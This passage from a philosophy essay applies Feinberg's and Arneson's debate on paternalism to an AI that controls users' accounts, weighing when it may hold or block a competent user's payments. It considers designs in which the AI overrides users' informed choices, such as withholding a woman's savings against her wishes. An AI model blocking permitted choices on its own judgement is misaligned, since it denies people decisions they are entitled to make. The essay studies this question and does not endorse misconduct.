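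A welfare floor applies to everyone, so its defenders can say that it singles nobody out as incompetent. But they would have to tell the woman in version A that she fully understands the risk and is still not allowed to take it. Neither new information nor recovery would give her a reason to accept that.

### Feinberg's case from personal sovereignty

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, argues from this point of view. He asks readers who think it absurd to protect a self-harming choice to imagine being stopped themselves. You would welcome correction if you were wrong about a fact. But you would not want your rescuers' judgement to replace yours if you disagreed with them about which risks were worth taking, or if you had knowingly given up some of your own good for a cause. Feinberg then asks how you could prefer a different rule for other people.

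He distinguishes four ways of relating a person's right to decide to her own good:

- The right matters only because using it usually promotes her good.
- The two never conflict, because interference always does more harm than it prevents.
- The right is basic, and it prevails when the two conflict.
- Neither has priority, so others must weigh them case by case.

Feinberg thought Mill was tempted to say that a person's right to choose never conflicts with their own good, but could not have shown it. Feinberg held that the right prevails when they conflict, because only this amounts to personal sovereignty, which he modelled on a nation's authority over its territory. Sovereignty is all or nothing. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, as fighter jets over its capital do, although less seriously, and the boat's owners can't excuse the intrusion by saying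 it was small and convenient. A welfare floor fits best with the view that the right should be weighed against the person's good, with the weighing done once in advance for everybody.

For Feinberg, a person is sovereign over her body, privacy and property, and over decisions that mainly affect her. He describes a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and rises fresh for work. His colleagues may be sad for him and think he is wasting his talents, but that doesn't give them authority over his evenings. On this view, once an AI has found the choice of the woman in version A sound, it infringes her sovereignty if it holds her money for even an hour.

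Feinberg also mentions a more modest position for liberals who don't want to argue about seat belts. They could make the protection absolute only for life's critical decisions, such as those about careers, marriage and religion. A designer who adopted this position would have to decide whether spending one's life savings is a critical decision. For the woman in version A, who has wanted to do this for years, it probably is.

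### Arneson's reply

Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) defended something close to hard anti-paternalism, which protects any free choice by a competent adult, however confused. By 2005, Arneson thought the principled arguments against hard paternalism had failed, and he described soft paternalists as fighting a war on two fronts.

Arneson argues that Feinberg can't make the natural complaint about hard anti-paternalism, that it lets people ruin themselves for nothing, because his own rule allows the same thing whenever the choice is voluntary. He also can't simply appeal to self-determination against hard paternalists, since he would already stop people from doing what they freely but confusedly want. He can rely only on the difference between choices that are voluntary enough and choices that are not, and both hard paternalists and hard anti-paternalists doubt that this difference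 is important enough to justify his position.

The comparison with nations doesn't help Feinberg either because, as Arneson points out, a nation may base its policies on delusions without justifying an invasion. Feinberg noted that other countries may intervene to stop a state from exterminating some of its people, because the victims have rights of their own, whereas a person's organs and desires have none. But this difference makes a person's sovereignty stronger than a nation's, which favors the hard anti-paternalist.

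Feinberg's side has a better answer. If kidnappers force a president to sign a treaty, or a forger signs it for her, other countries needn't treat it as her nation's decision. Similarly, an AI needn't treat an instruction as the woman's own if she gave it under threat or while delirious. The analogy works less well for ordinary mistakes, which governments often make. A designer who relies on sovereignty should therefore define "uninformed" narrowly, particularly when the AI knows far more than its user.

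#### Whether the right can be absolute

Arneson next argues that no right is plausible as an absolute. Stealing someone's spare shirt button violates her property rights but barely harms her. Similarly, a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both restrict people for their own good, but the theocracy is far worse. Arneson regards insisting on the right as fanaticism when a slight interference would prevent enormous harm.

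Arneson tests this on a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg would defend the law without paternalism, because it protects walkers who never thought of the danger, spares the public some hospital bills and saves hunters from the horror of shooting somebody. Arneson removes these reasons by imagining that every walker knows the risk and has insurance, and that the hunters would feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is good, which suggests that the walkers' own safety was already a good enough reason for it.

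The argument is hard to resist when interfering imposes only a slight burden. If the venture in version A will still be open next week, making the woman wait a night burdens her very little and might save her from poverty. A soft paternalist can respond by conceding that the right is not absolute while maintaining that it is very strong.

Feinberg himself came close to accepting a welfare floor when he discussed a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist, whom Feinberg calls Boris, signs a document giving the peasants the estates he will inherit. The document can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he begs. Years later he has lost his ideals and does beg. Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, but that she may be right to break it if keeping it would make Boris permanently miserable, because standing by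 can be too inhumane. He adds that she should then admit she is breaking an obligation, not pretend that it has lapsed.

An AI could have an exception of this kind, stated just as openly. But Boris's wife breaks one promise once, while an AI that applied the same reasoning to millions of customers would have to decide in advance which miseries were bad enough to justify an exception. Slight interferences would then become routine instead of rare departures from the rule, though the burden on any one customer might still be small.

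#### Good and bad choosers

Arneson also objects that the rule is unfair. Some people choose well because of genes and an upbringing they did nothing to earn. Paternalism could help a poor chooser a great deal, but it would do almost nothing for a perfect chooser, who always picks her best option. The trigger stops only some of the poor chooser's mistakes, and the choices it lets through still tend to turn out worse than a good chooser's.

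Poor choosers also tend to be worse off already, so anyone who thinks benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people has a reason to favour hard paternalism. Arneson says the opposite view looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". An AI that sends whatever its customers competently ask it to may serve a retired fund manager very well but do rather badly by someone who has always trusted his hunches.

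But a floor blocks the fund manager's one carefully chosen gamble, and it does nothing for the man with hunches if his mistakes leave him just above the minimum. If an AI instead tried to identify bad choosers, it might rely on prejudice. Begon warns that even setting the threshold for voluntariness can perpetuate mistrust of certain groups.

A society can also let people take financial risks, then use benefits and bankruptcy law to help those who lose their money. This seems best when the loss is financial and the safety net is good. But an AI company can't create a safety net where none exists, and benefits can't reverse a death. Arneson's argument is therefore strongest for harms that can't be repaired.

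#### The duty not to waste one's life

Arneson's hardest example is Tom, a young man who wants to die because of a disappointment, such as not getting a job or losing the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter to another adopter. Arneson stipulates that Tom is competent and knows he would get over it. On Feinberg's view, others would apparently be wrong to stop him by force.

Arneson thinks this is badly wrong. He argues that each of us is partly a trustee of our own life, with a duty to make something worthwhile of it for ourselves or others. The duty fades when illness leaves little except suffering, so he can accept suicide to escape unbearable pain while rejecting Tom's. He admits that the duty is vague, and he would consider coercion only when someone egregiously failed in it.

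*Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) argues on Feinberg's behalf that Arneson plays down certain drawbacks of hard paternalism, though it allows that they may be worth accepting. It agrees that Arneson's proposal fits our intuitions about such cases, but objects that the proposal needs an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, roughly one that measures a person's interests by an ideal of how to live rather than by her own wants. The trigger was meant to avoid relying on contested views of this sort.

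In practice, nobody who met Tom tonight could be sure he was competent, and Feinberg would let them keep him safe while they found out. The dispute is about what they may do once they know he is competent. Few real cases are likely to reach that point, but in those that do, a defender of the trigger must accept Feinberg's answer or make an exception for death.

### How far Feinberg's "welfare interests" already form a floor

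A designer could set a welfare floor at the minimum amounts of Feinberg's welfare interests, which are basic needs such as health, property and physical security. Feinberg thought that most people's welfare interests also include an essential minimum of freedom.

Welfare interests also affect overrides through Feinberg's sliding scale, which requires a choice to be more voluntary when it threatens one of these interests than when only the person's comfort is at stake. Grill calls this a compromise with consequentialism, the view that only results matter, because a person's good can then indirectly override her liberty.

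But Feinberg did not think welfare interests could justify overriding a choice that meets the higher standard. This was partly because he thought a person's good depends ultimately on what she wants for its own sake, and welfare interests are mostly means to that. In unusual circumstances they lose their value. A man has an interest in being ill, for example, if a dictator will send him to the salt mines when he is healthy. The woman in version A needs money for what she cares about, which is backing the venture. If the AI protects her ability to pursue her aims by stopping her from spending the money, it defeats the aim she has now.

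A defender of the floor can reply that she will want other things later and will need money for them. Feinberg thought her present self had the authority to make that trade, just as people can run up debts they will later regret. Somebody who thinks that a person at 70 has a claim against the person she was at 58 will find a floor much more attractive.

Because Feinberg's list includes freedom, a floor made from it would sometimes forbid overrides as well as permit them. For example, an AI that took over the woman's accounts to keep her above the poverty line might leave her with less than the minimum control over her own life.

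### Ruin, servitude and a box of socks

Grill has a case that resembles version A. An intelligent, calm and well-informed woman starts across a bridge that she has judged to be safe, but she has made one small error and the bridge will almost certainly collapse. Her choice is highly voluntary, but Grill thinks we should obviously stop her. An AI could usually avoid this dilemma by pointing out the error. If the woman in version A had misread a decimal point in the company's accounts, she would presumably thank the AI for telling her. The trigger permits her ruin if and only if she has heard the AI's reasons and still disagrees. The floor would save her money in that case, but it would override a decision that she was fully able to make.

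Permanent servitude is a harder test. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who agrees to become another person's slave in return for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research. He is sane, informed and under no threat. Mill would not let such a contract bind him, because he thinks a principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up their freedom. Feinberg replies that how much freedom a man has and who has the authority to decide are separate questions. If rescuers drag someone kicking across the border from a police state into a democracy, he gains freedom, but they have still overruled him.

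So if the man's choice is voluntary enough, both Feinberg's principle and the trigger allow it. A welfare floor that included minimum freedom would still allow an AI to stop him.

Feinberg found other reasons for the law not to enforce the contract. Enforcement would mean manhunts, forced returns and the prosecution of anyone who helped the man escape. Without it, he could still serve for as long as he liked and leave if he changed his mind. An AI could take a similar position. Suppose a user asks it to hand his accounts and messages to an employer permanently and to ignore him if he ever objects. The AI could help him take the job but refuse to enforce the arrangement against him, since doing so might help the employer abuse him. But if it refused only to preserve his freedom, and he had no other way to make the bargain, the refusal would be hard paternalism.

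Begon mentions the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, who argues that valuing people's control over their lives gives us a reason to limit choices that would destroy that control. A designer who agreed could add a floor that covers only the loss of future choice. That floor would prevent the servitude but still let the woman in version A choose poverty.

Suppose that the woman in version C, during her manic episode, orders forty identical socks for £60. She may lack the capacity to decide this, but the order endangers nobody, so neither rule gives the AI a reason to step in. According to Begon, the philosopher Steven Wall points out that a rule based on autonomy alone, with no reference to harm, would permit interference with choices that do little or no harm. The trigger therefore has to keep its requirement of danger, and applying it takes some judgement about what counts as danger.

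### Combining the two rules

That requirement means the trigger, like MedEthEx's rule for challenging a patient's refusal, was a combined rule from the beginning. A designer who wants to bring in a floor can do so in three ways:

- The AI overrides a choice only if it is defective and would leave the person below the minimum.
- The AI overrides a choice if it is defective and dangerous, or if it would leave the person below the minimum.
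- The AI tests only choices that could leave the person below a low minimum, and overrides those that fail.

In an invented example, 100,000 choices carry some risk of real harm, and 1,000 of them are defective. The floor applies to the 2,000 choices that could take the person below the minimum, of which 200 are defective. As in the earlier screening example, the test catches 90% of defective choices and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones.

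| Rule | Choices tested | Defective choices overridden | Sound choices overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 100,000 | 900 | 4,950 |
| Floor alone | 0 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Either condition | 98,000 | 920 | 6,660 |
| Both conditions, testing everyone | 100,000 | 180 | 90 |
| Low floor decides when to test | 2,000 | 180 | 90 |

Overriding a choice when either condition is met gives the most protection but also takes away the most liberty. It would block 6,660 sound choices, including all 1,800 that could take a competent person below the minimum. Arneson might see many of those 1,800 interventions as saving people from disaster, whereas Feinberg would see every one as a violation.

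Requiring both conditions reduces the wrongful overrides to 90. It also lets 820 defective choices through, though 800 of them leave the person above the minimum. If the AI tests only people whose choices would leave them below that same minimum, it overrides exactly the same choices but questions 98,000 fewer people. Being questioned about one's state of mind is unpleasant in itself, so there is little reason to test everyone under a rule that requires both conditions.

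Like a welfare floor, a low minimum for testing fails to protect people who stay above it even after a loss, such as a fraud victim with a good pension.

The AI could avoid this by using a different threshold for each defect. Looking up a company in a public register takes little effort and doesn't intrude on the woman, so the AI could do it for any large payment to a stranger and hold the money if she still believed a proven lie. Questions about her sleep and her reasoning are much more intrusive, so the AI could save them for choices that might put at risk her home, her health or most of what she lives on, unless she had asked it to raise them sooner. It might offer every customer a private way to ask for help if they are being threatened, whatever the amount.

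This arrangement would still let the woman in version A send her money and the benevolent man enter servitude if he passed every test. A company that could not accept one of those results could add a floor for that harm alone, such as death or the permanent loss of freedom. That would be hard paternalism, and the company should tell customers so before they give the AI control of their accounts.
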